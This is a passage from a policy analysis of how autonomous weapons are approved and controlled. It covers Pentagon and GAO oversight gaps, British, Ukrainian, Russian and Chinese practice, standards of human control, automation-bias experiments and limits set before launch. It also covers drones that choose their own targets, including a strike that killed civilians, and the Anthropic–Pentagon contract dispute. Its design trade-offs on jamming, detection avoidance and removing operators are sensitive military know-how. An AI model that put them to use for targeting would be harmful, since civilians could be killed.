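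These figures cover weapons of every kind, and nobody has published how many of the 110 efforts involve autonomous ones. The services test their own weapons, so the other 95 or so may still have been tested. But an army that wanted the imagined swarm quickly would probably use the fast-track route, and the test director's staff might never see its test plan. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the test director's office needs an explicit duty to oversee fast-track programmes.

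A second GAO report, from 14 October 2026, looked at whether the Pentagon follows its own guidance on responsible AI. That guidance includes six broad tenets from a 2021 memo, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. GAO chose ten AI projects from ten parts of the Pentagon and surveyed an official from each project. The projects included automatic target recognition and tools for surveillance and tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their project in operations.

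The survey shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. It covered only ten projects, a small part of the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon counted in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

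The tenets also aren't binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described the document to KJZZ as "a memo, right, at the end of the day". The senior review is stricter. Officials may not approve an autonomous weapon with AI for fielding unless it is consistent with the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy and someone has arranged to monitor it. An official who didn't know about monitoring could not truthfully meet the second condition. But Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026 and that the division responsible had filled three of its ten posts. A council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss such problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to fill the staffing gaps and give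 the council a charter.

### When delay counts as a risk

In autumn 2026 the Pentagon issued a memo to speed up the approval of weapons that stop drones. Its press release, republished as The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, explains that officials must now treat delay itself as an operational risk. ("Department of War" is a secondary name that the Pentagon adopted in 2025, and "counter-UAS" means counter-drone.)

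Suppose a base commander wants a gun that shoots down small drones. Under the memo, officials should reuse test results and approvals from comparable cases. If testing so far indicates that the risk is low or manageable, they can grant an interim approval, perhaps for six months or with conditions, while testing continues. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use unless a change has created a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their review within ten days of receiving the information they need. If an official hasn't acted after 30 days, the commander's side notifies the Secretary of Defense's office.

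The memo doesn't change Directive 3000.09 or the rules for using counter-drone weapons. It probably doesn't need to change the directive, because the senior review already exempts jammers that find their own targets and supervised guns that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed drone attacks. Most of the wait comes from other offices, such as those that license radio frequencies or certify software as secure.

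Treating delay as a risk is sensible in principle, because drones can kill people at an undefended base while officials ask for more testing. However, the memo's incentives favour approval. An official who refuses a request must send written reasons to the task force that promotes counter-drone weapons, and the release mentions no similar duty for one who agrees. Delay mainly endangers the troops who asked for the weapon, while a hasty approval may endanger the pilot of a passing aircraft. This difference matters more in American airspace than over a battlefield, because most aircraft in American airspace are civilian.

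Interim approval can be the more careful choice if the conditions are strict and someone collects the results. For example, officials could gather months of evidence on a gun that may fire only at small, slow objects below 150 metres before anyone relaxes the limits. Interim approval becomes dangerous if officials keep renewing it and never complete the remaining tests. The Pentagon reissued the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), and it is too early to know how officials are using it.

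### Britain, Ukraine and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main AI rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. They apply to AI throughout the ministry, including office software, and put into practice five ethical principles from 2022, one of which is reliability. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks of what they are building, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Military lawyers separately review new weapons under Article 36, which is a treaty obligation for Britain.

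Both countries would review the imagined swarm closely, the Pentagon because the drones select their own targets and the British ministry because they use AI in a way that could kill people. CSIS worries about software that picks targets and passes them to simple drones. The British approach deals better with this case, because the software would count as AI with serious risks whether or not anyone called it a weapon. But an older automatic gun that follows fixed rules contains no AI and could fall outside JSP 936, though it would still need safety and legal reviews. JSP 936 also leaves more to the judgment of whoever scores the risk and, like the Pentagon's policy, sets no numerical limit on wrong attacks.

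In Ukraine, the Ministry of Defence approves drones for military use through a process called codification, which gives each product a stock number so that the armed forces can buy and supply it. The government simplified the process for drones during the war. Front-line units also try out products and send complaints to the makers, who may change the software within days. Engineers therefore learn how their products perform against a real enemy who adapts, which American test ranges struggle to provide. But this feedback is a poor way to find rare errors, because units notice when a drone misses a tank but may never learn that it hit a civilian van. Ukraine is bound by Article 36, but it doesn't appear to have published a special procedure for weapons that select their own targets.

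China is also bound by Article 36. It has published position papers on military AI and autonomous weapons, but no document like Directive 3000.09 that names the officials who approve a weapon or the tests it must pass. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether China has a special procedure for autonomous weapons or, if it does, how strict it is compared with the American one.

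## What human control requires

Officials who approve an autonomous weapon also have to decide how much control people must keep over it. The three main standards in the debate are "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", "meaningful human control" and "a human in the loop". These standards permit different weapons, although they sound alike and officials sometimes treat them as equivalent.

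### Three standards

US Department of Defense policy requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't specify when they must do so. An officer who chooses an area and a type of target and then launches a swarm may meet this standard, even if nobody looks at the individual targets. According to Just Security, American diplomats called the phrase deliberately vague in 2016 because the right level of judgment changes with the surroundings. This vagueness is reasonable for a department that owns both ships' guns and attack drones, but it makes it hard to show that any particular weapon fails the standard. The Senate's draft defence act would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS reports that the draft doesn't define those levels.

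The British campaign group Article 36 put forward the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many governments and scholars have adopted it. Its core idea is that people, not computers, should control decisions about lethal force and remain morally responsible for them. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude nominal control, but supporters disagree about what else it excludes. Some scholars insist that a person must start each attack shortly before it happens, while others think careful planning under NATO's normal targeting procedures is enough.

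"A human in the loop" usually means that a person chooses or approves each target. This is the easiest standard to check, because an inspector can see whether the weapon waits for approval. But it doesn't specify how much information or time the person must have when deciding.

| Weapon | Appropriate human judgment | Meaningful human control | A human in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's anti-missile gun in automatic mode, with the crew watching | Permitted | Disputed | Not permitted |
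| Forty drones that search a marked area for tanks for 20 minutes | Permitted if senior officials approve | Disputed | Not permitted |
| Drone whose operator approves every strike without time to look | Probably permitted | Not permitted | Permitted |

A strict reviewer could object to the hurried approvals in the last row, because the Pentagon's directive calls for controls that help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions". But the drone would probably count as semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from the senior review.

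A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that the directive keeps a human operator in the loop. That misstates the text, but the official may have been describing practice. In July 2026, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. But the official's claim doesn't fit a ship's gun in automatic mode, even as a description of practice, unless the person who switches the gun on counts as being in the loop.

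Some Pentagon documents seem to use "human in the loop" loosely. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine defines "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". That definition covers an officer who launches a swarm, even though she isn't in the loop in the usual sense. The doctrine also describes an expected move towards systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", a statement that doesn't specify which decisions are critical.

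### Two conditions for meaningful control

The most developed attempt to define meaningful human control is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. It starts from a theory that people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe phobia of open spaces, for example, may accept that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, yet stay indoors. His behaviour doesn't respond to a reason he accepts. The paper applies the same theory to people and machines acting together, and arrives at two conditions that a weapon must meet.

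Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one of these requirements tracking. The weapon, together with the people who use it, must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose a commander would attack a building only if there were no children inside. The system tracks her reason if it would detect any children inside and hold back. A good record isn't enough, because tracking depends on how the system would behave if the facts were different. They give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave good results but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

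The other condition, tracing, is that the weapon's actions must be traceable to at least one person who designed or used it. That person needs "a proper moral understanding" of the system, a phrase quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to software that advises them. The person doesn't have to be in control at the moment of the attack. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

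The drone whose operator approves every strike without time to look fails the tracking condition, at least with respect to her role. She would press the button even if children were standing beside the target, so her approval responds to the software's request and not to her reasons for attacking or holding back. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that the relevant reasons may be those of a commander, a designer or a legislator. The drone could therefore still satisfy the condition if its software reliably detected children and stopped the strike, but the operator's approval would then add nothing.

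The tracing condition is harder to judge. The operator never had a chance to understand what she was approving, but a commander may have set the pace knowing that she couldn't check anything. If he also understood how the software fails, the strikes trace back to him, much as the crash traces back to the driver's decision to drink. Investigators could then hold him responsible, but the weapon still wouldn't be under meaningful control, which requires both conditions. If he believed that her approvals were real checks, the drone might fail both.

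This account doesn't require an operator at the moment of attack. An autonomous weapon tested thoroughly for use in an empty stretch of sea might therefore meet the conditions, while a drone whose operator approves every strike fails them. Scholars who want a human decision for each attack would reject that result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that someone has to set a "reasonable threshold" for reliability, that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant, and that a weapon under meaningful control can still serve a bad purpose. Their conditions are therefore more useful for showing when human control is only nominal than for deciding whether to approve a given weapon.

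### Automation bias

Even an operator with time to check the software's output may not do so. Automation bias can lead an operator to approve a wrong target because the software proposed it, or to miss a danger because the software gave no warning. More accurate software can make this bias worse, because someone who has seen it be right 99 times has little reason to check carefully the hundredth time. Reviews of experiments have found more errors from automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

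*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task. Horowitz also worked on the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The researchers surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to view each partly obscured picture. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether it was right.

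Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount and dropped to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

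The pattern is plausible, but the differences are small, and changing an answer may be sensible if the advice is good. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, barely better than chance. Someone who is mostly guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

Three years later, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison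 group, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested (8.5%) as for one still in testing (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between them. The cadets' habit is a good one if the description is true, but an operator whose commander wrongly tells her that the software is well tested would be more likely to follow its mistaken advice.

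These results are encouraging for armies, but the experiment differed from combat. The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit and faced no danger, and they answered ten questions instead of watching a screen all night. They took the survey in 2025, after the public had had three more years of experience with AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove military training made the difference, and the experiment couldn't test whether people miss a danger when the software gives no warning. The Patriot crews of 2003 also had military training, and part of that training had taught them to trust the system.

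People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the number of rounds suggests that it includes people who were already right and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes and say that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but Aegis couldn't tell aircraft types apart.

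### Forty targets in two minutes

If software sends one operator 40 proposed targets in two minutes, she has three seconds to find each object in the picture, decide what it is, look for civilians nearby and press a button. The participants in the aircraft experiments had seven or ten seconds just to choose between two answers.

If an operator has two minutes to check 40 targets and takes ten seconds for each, she can check only 12. Suppose two of the 40 are wrong, she picks the 12 at random, and she catches every error among them. If she approves the other 28 unseen, there is about a 48% chance that she will approve both wrong targets, and on average she will approve 1.4 of them. If she needs 30 seconds for each target, checking all 40 takes 20 minutes, so the army would need ten operators to finish in two.

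The system's default matters as much as the number of operators. If the software attacks only the targets she has approved, she can let the other 28 lapse, though this means missing some real ones. If it attacks unless she objects, it will attack those 28 too, and the weapon is really an operator-supervised autonomous one. Even with the safer default, an army under pressure to keep up its rate of fire may produce much the same result by making it clear that operators shouldn't let targets lapse.

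The software could help her use the two minutes better. It could show her the targets it identified with the least confidence, though she would then miss any it misidentified with high confidence. It could also group the targets. If the 40 vehicles formed four columns of ten, she would have 30 seconds for each column, and the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows an operator to select a specific group. But this works only if each column really is one group, and she could easily overlook a civilian bus stuck in the middle of one.

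Real targeting staffs may have much more time than this. NOTUS mentions reports that AI helped American forces carry out 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That is one every 86 seconds, but staffs work in parallel and can prepare many targets in advance, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. Early reports said that Israeli officers using Lavender, the program that listed suspected militants, had only seconds per target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If so, commanders made the important decision about control before any operator looked at a name. Kahn and colleagues also note that an American corps using the Maven targeting platform needed only 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Such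 a large cut in staff is a good reason to ask how much checking each of the 20 people can do.

Giving an operator more time doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. Ramos concludes that AI should inform such decisions but never make them in close ground combat, because judging what people intend takes more than matching patterns. His case is mixed evidence for this, because a human made the mistake after weighing several human reports that agreed, and Ramos thinks software that pointed out contradictions might have prevented it. The case is better evidence that operators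 need independent information, since a second look at the same bad information would have led him to give the same order.

### Limits set in advance

People can also exercise control before launch, by limiting what the weapon is able to do. This is the main form of control over a weapon that selects its own targets, and it usually combines several limits:

- An area limit keeps the weapon away from places where the commander expects civilians.
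- A time limit leaves less opportunity for the situation to change.
- A limit on target types can restrict the weapon to tanks or radars and exclude people on foot.
- A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage if the software is wrong.
- An automatic shutdown ends the mission and disarms the warhead if the weapon reaches one of the other limits or detects a fault.

A simple calculation shows the value of a time limit. Suppose an area is empty at the last check, and civilian vehicles then enter at random, three an hour on average. The chance that at least one has entered is about 22% after five minutes, 63% after 20 and 86% after 40. These times run from the last check, not from the launch. In Just Security's example of a swarm sent after a tank formation, the sighting was already 20 minutes old, so a 20-minute search would bring the total to 40 minutes, even though the order allowed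 only 20. Most of the civilian vehicles would probably escape harm because the software would recognise them as civilian, but how many depends on error rates that are hard to measure.

Limits also have to complement each other. If the tank formation has scattered, an area limit doesn't settle whether a lone tank is still a permitted target. The commander has to decide that before launch, for instance by setting the drones to abort if they find fewer than five tanks together.

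### When the link is cut

Some of these limits survive jamming better than others. A time limit is the most robust, since it needs only an onboard clock. An area limit depends on navigation, which an enemy can also disrupt. A cap on the total number of attacks is fragile, because drones that have lost contact can't count one another's strikes. If a commander launches 40 one-way drones with a combined limit of ten attacks and the link fails, they could make 40. The safe solution is to arm only ten of them before launch.

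If the limits hold, the commander has still decided where, when and against what the weapon may be used. Investigators can still trace its attacks to her, and she can meet the tracing condition if she understands how the software fails. But she can no longer respond to anything new. If a line of refugees enters the area, a tank crew tries to surrender or the two governments agree a ceasefire, she may learn of it at once but have no way to call off the attack. The weapon then tracks only the reasons she had at launch, plus whatever changes its sensors can recognise. Designers can program it to stop when it detects people near a target, but that depends on the same kind of image recognition that may have misidentified the target.

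The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI require an ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Operators can't do that by radio to a jammed drone, so the drone would have to detect its own mistake, and one that has mistaken a bus for a tank may have no sign of the error. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is stricter about a weapon that can't stay within its limits. Such a weapon must stop its attack or get further input from an operator, and if it is jammed, it can only stop. But losing the link doesn't by itself put a drone outside its limits, so the directive doesn't require every jammed drone to stop.

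Requiring every drone to stop when it loses contact would be safer for civilians, but it would let an enemy defeat the attack with a jammer. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. Just Security describes two ways of dealing with it. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025, can operate where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly find and attack targets by itself. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 strikes on Russian airfields, people selected the final targets on their screens, and software helped the drones finish the attack if the signal failed.

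The Ukrainian method preserves more human control, because a person has seen the target and cannot control only the last part of the flight. It suited parked aircraft on military airfields, where little was likely to change in that time. It is less useful for finding mobile rocket launchers behind enemy lines if jamming prevents the operator from seeing them. An army that wants to search for such targets could set a different rule for each place. A drone that loses its link over open sea or an empty front might continue for a few minutes, while one near a town or a road that refugees might use would have to break off.

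## Where armed forces and suppliers have held back

Restraint here means declining to use autonomy that is technically available. An army shows restraint, for example, if it has its drones break off attacks near a town when they lose contact, even though they could have carried on without an operator. An army that keeps an operator only because its software can't find a tank is not showing restraint, and it will presumably remove the operator once the software improves.

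Restraint is hard to separate from inability in practice, because an army may be able to build an autonomous weapon but not a reliable one. The ALMA test showed that a cheap drone can pick out a vehicle and attack it, and Tom's Hardware notes that a related Swedish demonstration ran on a computer board that hobbyists can buy. Many armies could probably build something similar, so those that don't are holding back in a weak sense. But if their only reason is that the drone would hit too many wrong vehicles, they may change their minds when the error rate falls. Their reasons for holding back are therefore a better guide to what they will do later than their current practice is.

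### Ukraine

Many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock. A person marks a target on the video, and guidance software then steers the drone towards it even if jamming cuts the link. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль*, which relays a Business Insider report from August 2026, quotes Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He said that links also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, depends on a Starlink satellite connection, and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellite. Some drones also find their own way by matching camera images to stored satellite maps. But he said that all the systems now on the battlefield still have people in the loop to a large extent.

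Ukraine also uses small swarms, and these leave more to the software. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* describes a typical group of one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, which may carry up to 25 small bombs each. The operator sets a target zone, orders strikes on targets marked in the video, and can abort the mission. The drones use each bomber's distance, battery and remaining bombs to work out when it should attack, and they continue until they recognise that they have destroyed the target. The software therefore largely determines when the attack stops, and if it doesn't recognise a wreck, the drones could still be bombing when medics arrive, unless the operator notices and aborts.

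The largest public figure for autonomous attacks comes from Lorenz Meier, chief executive of Auterion, which sells the software. He claims that drones running it have made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, according to RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet summarising a Bloomberg report. Meier said that only hundreds of strikes used automatic target recognition, and that a person must still confirm any target the software picks. Most of the 6,000 were therefore probably target-lock attacks, and nearly all of them would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The total is also small compared with Ukraine's overall drone use, which CSIS puts at hundreds of thousands a month. Even if that meant only 200,000, the 6,000 strikes would equal 3% of one month's use.

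It is less clear why Ukraine keeps a person in the process. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy, so a formal rule against such weapons is unlikely to be the reason. Technical difficulty is part of the reason. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, both sides had trouble getting drones with machine learning to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both sides turned instead to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam. These drones keep a human pilot in control to the end, but only as a side effect of solving a technical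 problem.

Ukraine has not yet adopted AI that chooses a target and decides to attack, but it appears to be testing it. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to its defence ministry, said in June 2026 that such AI was in the early stages of combat testing on both sides, as tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* reports. This can be consistent with Zhluktenko's account if the tests are few, but it suggests that Ukraine has not committed to always requiring human confirmation.

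Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields, may be a partial exception to the usual practice. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal continued along planned routes and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. If the software matched any bomber of a given type, rather than a specific aircraft that an operator had marked, those drones selected their own targets. Ukraine had still chosen the airfields in advance, and there was little else on a military runway that the drones could mistake for a bomber.

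### Russia

Russia has gone further, although nearly all the evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how other countries see Russian weapons. The best-known example is the V2U, which has a wingspan of 1.2 metres, carries up to 3.5 kilograms and flies for about an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. Its main processor is an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial chip for robots. United24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the drone navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. An operator can also fly it manually through a mobile-phone link that uses a Ukrainian SIM card.

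The V2U's parts show that it could search for targets by itself, but not how often or how well it does so. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers as quite achievable for such a drone, because they look very different from anything else nearby. But both armies rely on civilian vehicles for much of their transport near the front, and these would be very hard for the drone to classify unless it detected uniformed soldiers getting in. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database built from press reports, lists a market attack that injured people. Because an operator can also fly the V2U, the entry is weak evidence that software chose the market.

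The evidence is better for a July 2026 strike in the city of Zaporizhzhia. A small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, investigators concluded that people had sent the drone to the area and that it then chose its own target, most likely propane tanks. Drones recovered in the region had no communication antennas, so nobody could have flown them remotely. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, adds that the wreckage contained unencrypted object-recognition software.

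Even if this account is right, the strike may not have been an error. If the Russian operators wanted to destroy the petrol station, the drone did roughly what they intended and chose only where to hit it. If they wanted the drone to look for military trucks nearby, the strike was an unintended engagement and the first well-supported case in which an attack drone's own target selection killed civilians. The list of objects the software was looking for might show what the operators wanted, but the wreckage can't.

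Mediafax's *Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome* cites a Ukrainian defence adviser who described a similar weapon, a version of the cheap Molniya attack drone with a camera and an AI flight computer but no radio. It reportedly flies to preset points and then searches for a target, and Russia has used it widely around Zaporizhzhia. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted in July, however, that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip a recovered Molniya contained.

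CSIS states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest, but later states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements seem to conflict, but they can both be true if the terms mean different things. For CSIS, end-to-end autonomy means that a person gives the drone a goal and the drone does the rest on board: it plans its route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike. A Molniya drone that follows preset points and then picks a target falls short of this because people planned the route, but it still meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

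This reading doesn't fully resolve the tension, because CSIS calls the V2U "fully autonomous" one sentence after denying that anyone has complete autonomy. It uses the stronger wording while arguing that the United States should hurry, and that wording helps its argument. Russia has very probably used weapons that select their own targets, but nobody outside its armed forces knows how many it has used or how often they hit the intended targets. Russia has shown less restraint than Ukraine, though how much less depends on what Ukraine is testing.

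### A British swarm trial

In a 2026 trial in Wales, eight quadcopters took off by themselves. Two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets standing in for a column of armoured vehicles. The swarm carried out a simulated bombing after a human operator gave permission. Izvestia.kiev.ua, summarising a story in the British newspaper The Telegraph, reports that companies built the swarm in four months with Ukrainian advice. The swarm's developers insist that only a person can authorise a strike.

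The British companies evidently could have left out the permission step, so including it was an act of restraint. But they gave up almost nothing by including it, because no enemy was shooting and the operator had no reason to hurry. It is also unclear whether the operator approved individual vehicles or the whole column. One of the companies, Applied Intuition, had made more than 200 test flights and was waiting to hear whether the Ministry of Defence would pay for more. The trial is therefore better evidence of how British companies present a swarm to their government than of how the army would use one in a war.

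### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can hold back by refusing to sell a product for certain uses. The best-documented example is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The military already used Claude for work including intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use".

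Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he argued that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

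Amodei gave no error rates or test results, so outsiders can't tell how far short he thinks the models fall. Target recognisers have performed poorly in snow, forest and camouflage, which offers some indirect support for his view, but they are small image programs, not large general-purpose models. The main disagreement was over who may set the limits, and it doesn't seem to have been about a particular weapon. Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two exceptions had not held up the military's use of Claude.

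The Pentagon holds that a contractor may not choose among lawful missions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. He accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). There is a reasonable argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that software won't stop working during an operation. CSIS similarly wants the government to own the software that coordinates its drones, so that no executive's decision can affect it.

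However, declining to sell a product for a stated use is different from switching it off in a battle. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A narrower rule can also address the danger of a sudden shutdown. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that Memorandum 11 requires vendors to get the government's approval before disabling or altering a model that troops depend on. A vendor could follow that rule and still exclude autonomous weapons from its contract.

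In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The government normally reserves that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and it can bar contractors from using Claude in their government work. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts split:

- In August a federal judge in California struck down one of them. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation".
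- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains the majority's reasoning. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates, and held that the law does not require malice. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because the contract talks failed, not because Anthropic had spoken out. The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but they disagree about the Pentagon's motive. The firm worries that the appeals ruling could reach much further, for instance to a logistics contractor that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection. Neither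 court had to decide whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December 2026, so that designation was still in force.

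The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. That is much broader than the two exceptions in Amodei's statement. Either the terms cover more than those exceptions, or Michael described them loosely. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", but the same article cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

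Anthropic claims that it lost billions of dollars in business by refusing, a figure that no court has assessed. Adevărul reports that the company raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, so it could bear the loss. A small drone company whose main customer is a defence ministry probably couldn't refuse for long.

Other large AI companies have loosened their published limits. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, and dropped the pledge in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024, but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons. Google and OpenAI could each change their policies alone, whereas Anthropic's exceptions depended on a contract that both sides had to accept. A supplier would find it harder to quietly abandon a contract than a policy,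 but the customer can choose another supplier. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon has since signed classified AI deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division.

Even a refusal by every maker of large models would have little effect on drones like the Swedish ones, because they run small image-recognition programs that are easy to obtain. It would matter more for the targeting software that CSIS worries about.

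### Pressure to remove the operator

Jamming is the most obvious reason to let a drone choose its own targets, but avoiding detection is another. Most Ukrainian detectors pick up control signals, so they miss the radio-free Molniya. Keeping an operator connected by radio makes a drone easier to detect as well as to jam. Fibre-optic cable solves both problems and keeps the operator, but its length limits the drone's range.

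Drones also take a lot of people to operate. By CSIS's count, a strike by one small piloted drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Flying 100 such drones at once would take 300 to 600. The three-drone Ukrainian swarm has a crew of three, or one per drone. Ukraine's army is smaller than Russia's and, UNIAN reports, hopes autonomy will let one person run many drones and make fewer decisions about each. Once software does the flying, most of the remaining work is checking targets, and an army short of people will be tempted to automate that next.

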